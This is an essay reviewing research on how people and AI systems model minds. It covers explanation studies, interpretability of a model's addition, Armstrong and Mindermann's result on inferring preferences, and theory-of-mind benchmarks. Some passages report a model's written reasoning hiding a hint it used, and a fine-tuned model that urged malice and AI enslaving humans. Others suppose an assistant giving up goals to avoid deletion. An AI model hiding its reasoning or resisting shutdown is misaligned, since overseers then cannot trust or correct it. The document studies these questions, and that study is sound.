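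Accuracy depended heavily on the follow-up question. When it changed only a word like "all" to "some", participants were right 82% of the time without any explanation, often by assuming the model would repeat its first answer. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Explanations raised this to only 40%.

Participants' comments show how an explanation could help or mislead them. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. In another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's later answer.

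More communication does not always help people who work alongside an AI system, either. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people shared a workspace with an AI agent. Two-way communication sometimes made the team perform worse. Performance depended on how well the person understood the agent, while the agent's ability to model the person made no significant difference.

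#### How a language model adds 36 and 59

An explanation can also describe a correct method that the model didn't use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

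If the first process narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Neither process carries a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15 and carry the 1.

A user who believed this account would correctly predict the answer, 95, so she would have no sign that the account was wrong. But she would mispredict the model's errors. She would expect totals that are 10 too small, which is what a child who forgets to carry always gets, but a process that combines a poor estimate with the correct last digit could just as well give a total that is 10 too large. She would also expect 32 plus 45 to be easier than 36 plus 59 because it involves no carrying, though the two may be equally easy for a model that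 never carries.

The mismatch arises because the model learned to add by being trained to get sums right, but learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Its training did not require its explanation to match its method.

People also give false explanations of their own behavior, as Carruthers's split-brain patient did when he said he had got up to fetch a Coke. But the listener has a mind like the patient's, so even an invented reason is usually one that could lead a person in his position to do the same thing. An LLM's human-like explanation may describe a process that could produce the behavior in a person but doesn't exist in the model.

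Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can affect what the model does next, but it can still leave out why the model chose its answer. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

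### Is an assistant a human character?

People's failures to predict AI systems so far have partly concerned the systems' skills and mechanisms. There is a serious argument that human intuition should be better at predicting an assistant's personality.

Much of the text that an LLM learns to predict is about people. The LLM can better predict what a frightened or stubborn character will say next if it captures how fear and stubbornness affect what people say. Post-training then makes the model reliably produce one kind of character, a helpful assistant. Anthropic proposed a version of this idea in 2026, called the "persona selection model".

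If this is right, a user can predict an assistant by imagining a helpful, well-read person who can't see the room and may not remember yesterday's conversation. The assistant's underlying mechanisms could still be as different from a person's as the method of addition is. Like gemini modeling, the argument requires only that some thoughts play similar roles in both minds.

A text predictor can also depart from this picture in ways that a person wouldn't. Suppose a story mentions a washed-out bridge and then has a driver set off towards it, unaware of the danger. The bridge wouldn't affect what a real driver said as she started the car, but the writer mentioned it for a reason, so a good predictor of the text may give her a line about having a bad feeling. The character then seems to know about something that she hasn't seen but the model has read. An assistant might similarly behave as if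 it knew what its user intended or what was in a file it had never opened, because the conversations it learned from went smoothly.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns more generally against assuming that other minds work like ours. The title refers to the aliens of television science fiction, who may be made of crystal but think like modern English speakers. He argues that we evolved to predict others by putting ourselves in their place because the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail worked much like their own.

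He thinks we have no other method as powerful. A brain is far too complicated to predict from general knowledge of how it works, and we can predict one only by setting our own brain to imitate it. This is a strong form of simulation theory, and the same limit follows from it. We can imagine being angrier than we are, but we can't feel an emotion that no human has, just as we can't rearrange our visual system to see in four dimensions.

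Yudkowsky's clearest example is natural selection, which produces intricate designs without feelings or foresight. He says biologists needed experiments and mathematics to stop treating it as if it thought like a person. He expects the habit to be as hard to break with AI, because people don't notice when they are using themselves as the standard.

The essay predates today's chatbots, and its examples are minds with no human source. An assistant trained on billions of human sentences, however, may lack the emotion a sentence expresses and still produce the sentence at the right moment, because its training rewarded doing so. The essay's warning applies better to what happens inside the assistant, and to situations that no human writer has been in.

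Memory and copying create many such situations. A person who makes a promise on Monday can feel bound by it on Tuesday, but an assistant without access to Monday's conversation can't take its promise into account. Copies of one model may also answer the same question differently. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants had to predict the average of thousands of answers from one system, a kind of average that no individual person has.

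### What would settle the disagreement?

The two sides disagree on what people can infer from one fact about an assistant. If assistants are human-like characters, their traits should go together as they do in people. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues gives this view some support. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Someone imagining a person who secretly sabotages other people's software might have expected that person to be malicious in other ways too.

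GPT-4o's choices in the experiment by He and colleagues count against the persona argument, because it was generous with a stranger but did not cooperate with one. Defenders of the argument could reply that participants imagined the wrong character, perhaps an ordinary person instead of an assistant eager to seem fair. This reply is reasonable, but defenders need to describe the character well enough that someone can predict the choices before seeing them. Otherwise they could explain any set of choices afterwards by picking a suitable personality.

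A fairer test would give one group a developer's description of an assistant's character and another group a description of a person with the same traits. The first group would predict the assistant's choices in situations they had not seen, and the second would predict the person's. Researchers would then compare the predictions with what the assistant and a number of people with those traits did. The persona argument implies that the two groups would do about equally well, while Yudkowsky's warning implies that the first would do worse and err towards what a human would have done. None of the forecasting studies described here made this comparison.

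The choice of situations would matter a lot. If the questions were about lending money or keeping a secret, the assistant would have read thousands of human answers to them and could give the expected reply just by imitating those answers well. A harder question is what an assistant does when it learns that its operator will delete this copy and keep the others. It may well produce a moving speech about death, because it has read many in fiction. To find out whether the speech predicts its behavior, researchers would have to test whether the assistant gives up another goal to avoid deletion.

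## Can behaviour alone show what an unfamiliar mind wants?

Suppose researchers ran that test and the assistant did give up another goal to avoid deletion. It might want to survive, or it might only be doing what characters in its position do in fiction. Further tests could rule out particular explanations, but they could not leave only one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what she wants.

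### One lunch, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A planner *p*, which includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns *R* into behaviour. The result is the person's policy *π*, a complete list of what they do in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

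Take Maya, who can have soup or salad in the canteen at work and takes the soup.

| How Maya chooses | Value of soup to her | Value of salad to her | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes what she values most | 1 | −1 | Soup |
| She takes what she values least | −1 | 1 | Soup |
| She takes soup whatever she values | Any | Any | Soup |

Most people would assume the explanation in the top row. In the middle row, Maya hates soup but always acts to get the least of what she wants. Her planner, −*p*, treats any reward function as the rational planner, *p*, would treat its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If her rewards are also reversed, the minus signs cancel, and −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. In the bottom row, her planner produces *π* from every reward function, so she could want anything and still behave this way.

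Watching Maya for longer doesn't show what she wants. If she takes the salad in hot weather, she could be rational and prefer salad on hot days, anti-rational and prefer soup on hot days, or indifferent with a habit that depends on the weather. Assuming that she is only partly rational doesn't help either. For any account of what she wants and how she goes wrong, reversing both parts gives another account that fits her behaviour equally well.

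The difference matters to a colleague who offers to fetch her lunch. If he brings soup when she prefers salad, or salad when she prefers soup, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. He can limit her expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but without further assumptions he can't guarantee anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever someone does on another's behalf, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

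### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right answer

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation of Maya's behaviour is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to reject it, even though it seems absurd.

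The indifferent explanation is also very simple. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function also determines the behaviour, because running the planner on the rewards produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Adding "she does this regardless, and she wants nothing" to such a description of what Maya does barely lengthens it, so the indifferent explanation is close to the shortest possible.

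The explanation that Maya always wants to do exactly what she does is just as short. Suppose the canteen sells soup and salad in closed boxes and one day swaps the labels, so Maya picks the box marked soup and takes a salad back to her desk. We would say that she wanted soup and made a mistake. But if we assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then she wanted salad that day, and none of her actions can ever count as a mistake.

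A sensible explanation of Maya's behaviour has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes, which takes extra information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Maya would have to state how strongly such things influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones. They offer this as a conjecture, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not pick out the sensible explanation, because that explanation always has a mirror image of about the same length.

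The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the right account of Maya in a single character, but only if they already knew that account. The result holds for any language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program.

Natural selection doesn't settle the matter either, because it acts on what animals do. A creature that hated eating and always did what it hated most would be as well fed as any other. Daniel Dennett suggested that we could take the intentional stance towards creatures on another planet if they had evolved, apparently because selection should favour true beliefs. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that selection favours useful beliefs. An animal that once fell ill after eating a berry may do well to treat all similar berries as poisonous, even if most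 are harmless. An observer who assumed its beliefs were true might conclude that it dislikes the taste.

### Why people agree about Maya

People would still agree that Maya likes soup. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

Two of Stich's examples show what such an assumption might look like. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. His data logically implied that it was dangerous, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees it flash, but does nothing.

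Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. We accept this as Oscar's excuse, but if Otto says the conclusion just never occurred to him, we suspect a hidden motive. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, we attribute Oscar's failure to his planner and Otto's to his reward function. According to Stich, we do this because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

When a capable person fails at an easy task, it is sensible to suspect that they didn't want to do it. But a differently built mind might prove difficult theorems and still fail to apply a simple rule. If a language model repeats an instruction and then doesn't follow it, a person may look for a motive because she can't imagine failing, without one, to act on something she has just said.

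In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong attributes the shared assumptions to an empathy module that works much the same way in all humans. Maya and other people therefore reach similar conclusions about her, so there is something they can all agree to call "what Maya wants". The module also leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Weakening it would reduce these mistakes but cause more mistakes about humans. Armstrong expects humans and an alien species to misjudge each other's motives however much information they have.

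It is uncertain whether there is a separate module, but simulation could supply the shared assumptions without one. An observer who imagines herself in the canteen uses her own planner in place of Maya's. With the planner fixed, she can infer much more from Maya's choice about what Maya wants. But if Maya's planner is different, the observer will infer the wrong wants, even from a perfect record of Maya's behaviour.

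### The alien who trusts emotional speeches

Armstrong tells a story about an alien who studies humans to illustrate how long such a mistake could last. She soon notices that people say different things depending on whether they are in public or in private, and whether they are emotional or calm. Members of her own species are most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too.

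She finds plenty of evidence. People praise a powerful man in public, mock him in private and then do as he asks. Their obedience fits the praise, so she decides the mockery is probably a bonding ritual between friends. When somebody calmly writes that strong emotions are authentic, she thinks he has accidentally revealed the truth.

People who wanted to correct the alien would probably take her aside and explain things calmly, but she discounts calm speech. She might even agree with them, because she thinks calm agreement is good manners, and they might leave believing they had convinced her. If they discovered their mistake, they could try making the same points emotionally in public. But other people would be making emotional speeches that contradicted theirs, and a speech calmly planned to sound emotional tends to sound odd. She would add a rule that such speeches are no more sincere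 than the calm opinions behind them. The rule is true, but it gives her another reason to ignore the people trying to correct her.

The alien in the story could do better by choosing a fact that people have a reason to lie about, such as whether a restaurant is losing money, and comparing what the owner says in each setting with his accounts. If his private statements kept turning out to be true, she would have a reason to trust private speech more generally. She would still have to assume that people who are honest in private about money are also honest in private about what they want, which she couldn't check against any accounts.

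Armstrong distinguishes a strong and a weak claim about an alien trying to learn how human minds work. The strong claim is that she could never succeed, even with unlimited time and perfect reasoning. The weak claim is that a clever, motivated alien with plenty of data could not succeed in a reasonable time.

The proof about planners and rewards supports the strong claim only for an observer who makes no assumptions about minds, and every real observer makes some. It doesn't show whether a few assumptions would be enough, with observation supplying the rest, or whether an observer would need a great many. Armstrong isn't sure whether the problem is solvable. His story makes the weak claim easier to believe, but it is one invented case, and the alien in it is unusually slow to doubt herself.

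### Charity, humanity and similarity

Philosophers have faced a related problem in asking how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Donald Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. He wrote that understanding others "requires us to find a great deal of reason and truth in them" (quoted in Ludwig, *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*). Charity rules out the anti-rational Maya, since there is no reason in how she chooses.

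An interpreter can also apply charity too generously. In a 1973 example by Richard Grandy, a guest arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden. To make the guest's statement true, an interpreter would have to take it as being about someone the guest has never seen.

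Grandy proposed replacing the principle of charity with a principle of humanity. It holds that interpreters should prefer the account on which a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected as ours would be. This allows someone to be wrong when we would have made the same mistake. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) similarly argues that strong versions of charity hinder psychologists and economists, who may have good reasons to interpret people as irrational.

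In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter more information than Armstrong and Mindermann do. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six constraints, several of them about Karl's language. Two matter most for what he wants. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which rules out both the anti-rational and the indifferent explanations. The second is that they should be roughly the ones we would have had in his place, given our way of learning from evidence and our basic values. Lewis allows for small differences caused by Karl's training, such as a taste for raw eel.

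Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs assumptions of this kind. But Lewis took his from what he called our common-sense theory of persons, and an octopus may share none of our basic values. Without assuming shared values, an interpreter can rule out fewer explanations of its behaviour. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that his question would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being. An interpreter of an octopus can at least study other octopuses, but the only things like a new kind of AI system may be its own copies.

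Lewis's constraints may not give a single answer even for humans. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same woman in different ways. They also consider whether decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, could single out one interpretation. The theory can represent a person's preferences as degrees of belief and desire if those preferences meet certain conditions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing versions of this method leave several interpretations open, don't apply to ordinary people, or require information the interpreter cannot have.

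Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a different difficulty, which is putting an animal's belief into words. A dog, Fido, watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes there is a bone there. But he knows nothing about what bones do in a body, and he couldn't tell a real one from a plastic one covered in flavoured soya. Psychologists might eventually list the exact shapes, smells and textures he responds to, but we still couldn't use that list to state his belief, because "Fido believes there is an object with these chemical properties" credits him with a knowledge of chemistry.

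According to Stich, when we say that someone believes that p, we mean that their mental state resembles the one that would lead us to say "p". This works if most of their related beliefs are like ours. Davidson thought these background beliefs had to be mostly true, while Stich thinks what matters is that we share them. The more they differ from ours, the less well our sentences describe what the person believes, until we cannot say what "the exotic and the insane" believe.

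Stich allows that Fido may have states that interact with perception and desire as our beliefs do but that none of our sentences describes. He thinks our concept of belief is too loose to settle whether these states count as beliefs. A rough description can still be useful, since anyone who says that Fido thinks there is food under the lawn will correctly predict that he digs. But the difficulty of describing beliefs presumably extends to wants, because an observer can't choose between reward functions for an octopus unless she can describe what each one rewards.

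### Could trade, brain access or labels help?

Some suggest learning what aliens want by trading with them, but interpreting their trades still requires assumptions about how they think. What a creature will give up for something seems more reliable than what it says, and people have traded with distant civilisations that may have thought very differently. But an anti-rational trader, who acts against its own desires, would give up as much for copper if it hated copper as a rational trader who loved it. An observer also has to assume that traders notice their opportunities. An alien who assumed this about humans might conclude that we don't care much about money, since we miss so many chances to make it.

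Interaction can still help with the weak problem. If the alien points out a profitable trade and people take it, she has reason to think they had simply missed it. But interaction can't solve the strong problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect observer already knows how Maya would respond to every possible offer.

Looking inside the mind provides information that behaviour doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only two particular cards could beat it, but Bob has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has them, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

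An observer who could read Alice's program might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. If she wanted Bob to win, the program would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But the program reveals what she wants only if the observer knows that the number labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no such labels. According to *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, even a person's complete algorithm does not determine what they want.

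Maya surely knows that she likes soup, and that knowledge must be somewhere in her brain, but an observer would still have to decide which brain activity counts as knowing what she wants and which only produces a confident answer, like the split-brain patient's claim that he was going to get a Coke. Armstrong grants that access to the brain would probably reduce how much else an observer has to be told. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds could make sense of what they found partly because they already knew the right sum, but nobody has a list of right answers for wants.

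A more promising reply is that people could teach an alien the word "want" by example. In the discussion of *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, one commenter argues that people learn what a doorknob is from a handful of examples, and that an alien could learn about human motivation the same way. Another participant objects that doorknobs exist in the world, while goals are interpretations that we put on agents. The commenter responds by describing a new factory worker whose colleague hits a machine whenever it is "flooping". The worker gradually learns roughly what flooping is, because it usually occurs with a certain noise or a loose belt. Similarly, an alien who saw enough labelled examples of people wanting to take a walk or braid their hair could form a rough idea of wanting.

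The objection about doorknobs does not show that the method would fail. The alien could learn to use "want" much as humans do without proving that any interpretation is uniquely correct. But the people who write the labels already share the necessary assumptions, so the labels supply the assumptions that observation could not. Such labels are harder to get for an unfamiliar mind. An octopus can't label its own behaviour, and a person who labelled it would rely on human assumptions. A language model can label its own behaviour, but it learned how from human text. The learner also has to trust the labels, and Armstrong's alien would have ignored any that people gave her calmly.

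### When prediction is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. The canteen staff only need to know how much soup to make. Even offering Maya a new dish may not show which is right. She will try the hot stew whether she likes hot food and takes what she likes, or hates hot food and takes what she hates.

The explanations have different implications when somebody tries to help Maya or changes how she makes decisions. If she became better at getting what she wants, a rational Maya would still take the soup, while an anti-rational Maya would switch to salad. A program that shows people manipulative advertisements might correctly predict that they will buy the product, yet wrongly conclude that they love it.

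Developers who improve an AI system's reasoning face a similar uncertainty. They may be able to predict that the present version will give up another goal to avoid deletion. If it does so because it wants to survive, better reasoning may make it more effective at avoiding deletion, but if it does so by mistake, better reasoning may remove the behaviour.

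## Can AI systems form their own models of people?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't show what someone wants, so an AI system that models people has to get some assumptions about them from elsewhere. In inverse planning, programmers write the assumptions in. A neural network trained to predict many different agents learns them from the agents in its training data. An LLM learns them from what people have written.

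### Inverse planning

A planning program works out how to reach a goal. Inverse planning reverses this process, using what somebody did to infer which goals would have made it sensible. The cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues developed it as an account of how people understand one another. In their best-known example, a student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck, and another truck may be parked out of sight around the corner. He walks past the Korean truck, sees a Lebanese truck around the corner, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a third truck, which sells Mexican food and hasn't come that day.

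Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The probability of a goal after watching someone is its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the behaviour if he had that goal, scaled so that the results for all the possible goals add up to 1. Suppose each kind of food is equally likely to be the student's favourite. The other numbers here are invented, but they reflect the assumption that people usually do what gets them what they want.

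| His favourite | Chance that he walks past the Korean truck | Chance that he turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Chance of both | Probability after watching him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Lebanese | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 14% |
| Mexican | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 70% |

The observer ends up 70% sure that the student wants something he never found. She can also infer his belief that the Mexican truck might be there, since he would have had little reason to go looking for it otherwise.

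Programs often calculate such chances by making the probability of an action proportional to e^(*βv*), where *v* is how much the action is worth to someone with that goal and *β* is how reliably he picks the better action. If *β* is 0, he wanders at random and the observer learns nothing. If *β* is negative, he tends to pick the worse action. Each chance in the table then becomes 1 minus its present value, and Lebanese food becomes the most likely favourite, at 49%. The programmer prevents this by making *β* positive, an assumption that could not have come from watching the student.

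The programmer also has to list the possible goals. Stretching one's legs isn't on the list, so if a student walked around the corner for that reason, the program would infer that he likes Mexican food.

### A network that learns by watching

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to predict agents' behaviour without a hand-written model of the agent. The agents were simple programs that moved around an 11-by-11 grid containing walls and coloured objects. In each round of training, a neural network, ToMnet, received recordings of one agent's behaviour in earlier grids and had to predict what that agent would do in a new one. One part of the network summarised the agent's behaviour in the earlier grids, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current grid, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction.

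Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a general theory of mind, which ToMnet learns from all the agents in its training, from an agent-specific one, which it forms about the particular agent it is observing. Their simplest experiment shows how the two work together. Agents chose among five actions, such as moving left or staying put. In one population, nearly every agent had one action it almost always took. In another, agents spread their choices much more evenly. If an observer who knows the first population sees a new agent move left once, the correct probability that it will do so again is about 96%. In the second population, it is 25%. ToMnet learned to make near-ideal predictions for the population it had trained on, and did worse on agents from the other.

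The researchers then used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some could not see the grid at all, some saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and made predictions about another 120. The researchers didn't label the agents by kind, but ToMnet learned to distinguish the kinds from the agents' past behaviour. It predicted, for instance, that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that kept to the wall on its right and one that kept to the wall on its left.

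ToMnet had access to the whole grid, so it predicted these agents' behavior without sharing their limitations. This supports the theory-theorist's claim that an observer can learn how a differently built mind behaves, at least when the mind is simple and the observer has seen many like it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the false-belief task. While an agent was away from the object it preferred, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it acted as if nothing had changed. The researchers report that ToMnet passed the test. It may have represented something like a false belief, or it may only have learned that agents don't react to swaps more than two squares away.

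*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for a large amount of training data as a limitation. Researchers can generate as many grid worlds as they like, but they can't record thousands of people's lives in the same way. The largest record of human behaviour they have is text.

### Early tests of language models

An LLM could learn a good deal about beliefs from its training text, but it could also learn the usual answers to psychologists' questions. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review several attempts to tell the two apart.

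Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know what the study was meant to show write forty new false-belief stories, so that a model could not have memorised them. In results published in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The same year, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language. But they used many existing tests, and critics objected that those tests were probably in the model's training data.

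In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered standard false-belief tasks in ways that should have changed the answer. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, often passed the original tasks but still attributed the false belief in the altered ones.

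Keller and Eisenmann also describe 2025 work by Pi and colleagues, which found that many of these errors occurred because the models often failed to infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this outright, many of the errors disappeared. The errors therefore don't necessarily show that the model had learned a pattern and knew nothing about beliefs. A model can know that seeing leads to believing and still get the answer wrong because it knows too little about bags. Similarly, a blind person may understand that sighted people learn by looking, but not know how much they can see through frosted glass.

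These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but such scores are still hard to interpret. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of opening a door for a colleague. You may do it because you have worked out that she wants to come through, or you may do it out of habit, and nobody watching could tell which. The paper also describes Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible moves, Maia correctly predicts a human player's next move about half the time, without explicitly representing what the player is thinking.

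### Playing against an opponent

In a game, a system has to respond to what its opponent does, so it has less chance to rely on a familiar story. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 LLM runs with 251 people in two such games.

In one game, participants played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and anticipated how the employee would react to its own choices. Participants thought they were playing against another person. They earned about 27.3 points a round.

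| Model | Points per round with plain instructions | Points per round when told to predict the employer's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, and neither did GPT-4.1 with the extra instruction. With plain instructions, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95% of rounds, a pattern that is easy to exploit.

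Gemini's earnings rose by more than half with the extra instruction, even though its predictions of the employer's choices were significantly worse than guessing. Better reading of the employer therefore can't explain its gain. DeepSeek's predictions were also no better than guessing. The instruction made DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 switch between working and shirking far more often, and groups that switched more tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may come from being less predictable.

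The other game was rock, paper, scissors, with letters in place of the usual names. There were three kinds of opponent, all programs. The simplest didn't model the other player, the next tried to predict the other player's move, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the other player predicting its own move. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose.

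Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices to estimate how sophisticated each player believed the opponent was. By this estimate, GPT-5 judged the opponent's sophistication more accurately than people did. But the researchers inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its choices rather than finding them inside the system, and players who more often judged the opponent correctly did not earn significantly more. The opponents were also programs following fixed rules. GPT-5's success is good evidence that it can adapt to such programs, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 would judge a human player equally well.

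### Acting to change a belief

Someone planning a surprise party has to predict what her friend will think and also make sure he doesn't see the cake. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether LLMs can plan actions that influence what people believe. They gave each model a list of facts and beliefs to bring about by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, but she should believe that the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

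Each model attempted 600 tasks, some of which combined several goals or required one character to have a belief about another's belief. The researchers also turned each task into a story in which the goal was already met, and asked the models what the characters believed. A model passed a story only if it answered every question correctly. Forty people did the acting version with a drag-and-drop display. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

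| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but completed only a third of the same tasks when it had to act. A test with only questions would have ranked it above GPT-5. GPT-5's success on a task's questions hardly predicted its success at acting. On 74 tasks it acted successfully but got the questions wrong, and on 62 it did the reverse.

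The failures are hard to interpret because people also failed 45% of these tasks, even though any adult knows that Olivia won't see the laptop move if she has left the room. People's mistakes probably came mostly from having to plan several moves without undoing earlier ones, and the same could be true of Gemini's.

The models also needed rather little knowledge of people to succeed. The task's characters believed only what they had observed, never guessed, and went wherever the player sent them. A real Olivia might wonder why she was being sent to the cafeteria. Slater and colleagues note that the characters are unrealistically compliant and that nobody in the task has a motive. They also found that the models' success varied more than people's did between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, even though the underlying problems were the same. This suggests that the models' skill still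 depended partly on the wording.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The table shows that some models can already plan to give a character a false belief when the rules are simple.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

An LLM processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. To look for a representation of belief, researchers give the model many stories in which a character either sees or misses an event. They record the activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of story apart. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about what the character believes.

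As with brain scans, finding information in an LLM's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. But researchers can alter these activations much more precisely than they can alter a person's brain activity. They can push the activations towards the values the probe associates with a different belief and see whether the model's answer changes. Wentao Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024. They used probes to read off what a character believed separately from what was true in the story, and altering the activations substantially changed how well the models did on mentalising tests.

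Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and traced how a model uses a story to answer a question about a character's beliefs. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

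According to them, the model first labels the characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second". At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to look back and find the matching drink label, "second". It then looks back again to find the word with that label, "coffee".

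The best evidence for this comes from copying activations between stories. In another story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations from the end of this story's question into the same place in the original story.

| Layers from which they copied | The original story's answer became | What the activations seem to have carried |
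|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | "The first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. The answer would have been "tea" if the middle layers had carried that word, and would have stayed "coffee" if they had carried something like "whatever Carla put in the cup". "Beer" makes sense only if they carried an instruction to fetch the first drink. It is hard to see how a model that had only memorised answers to such stories would produce this result.

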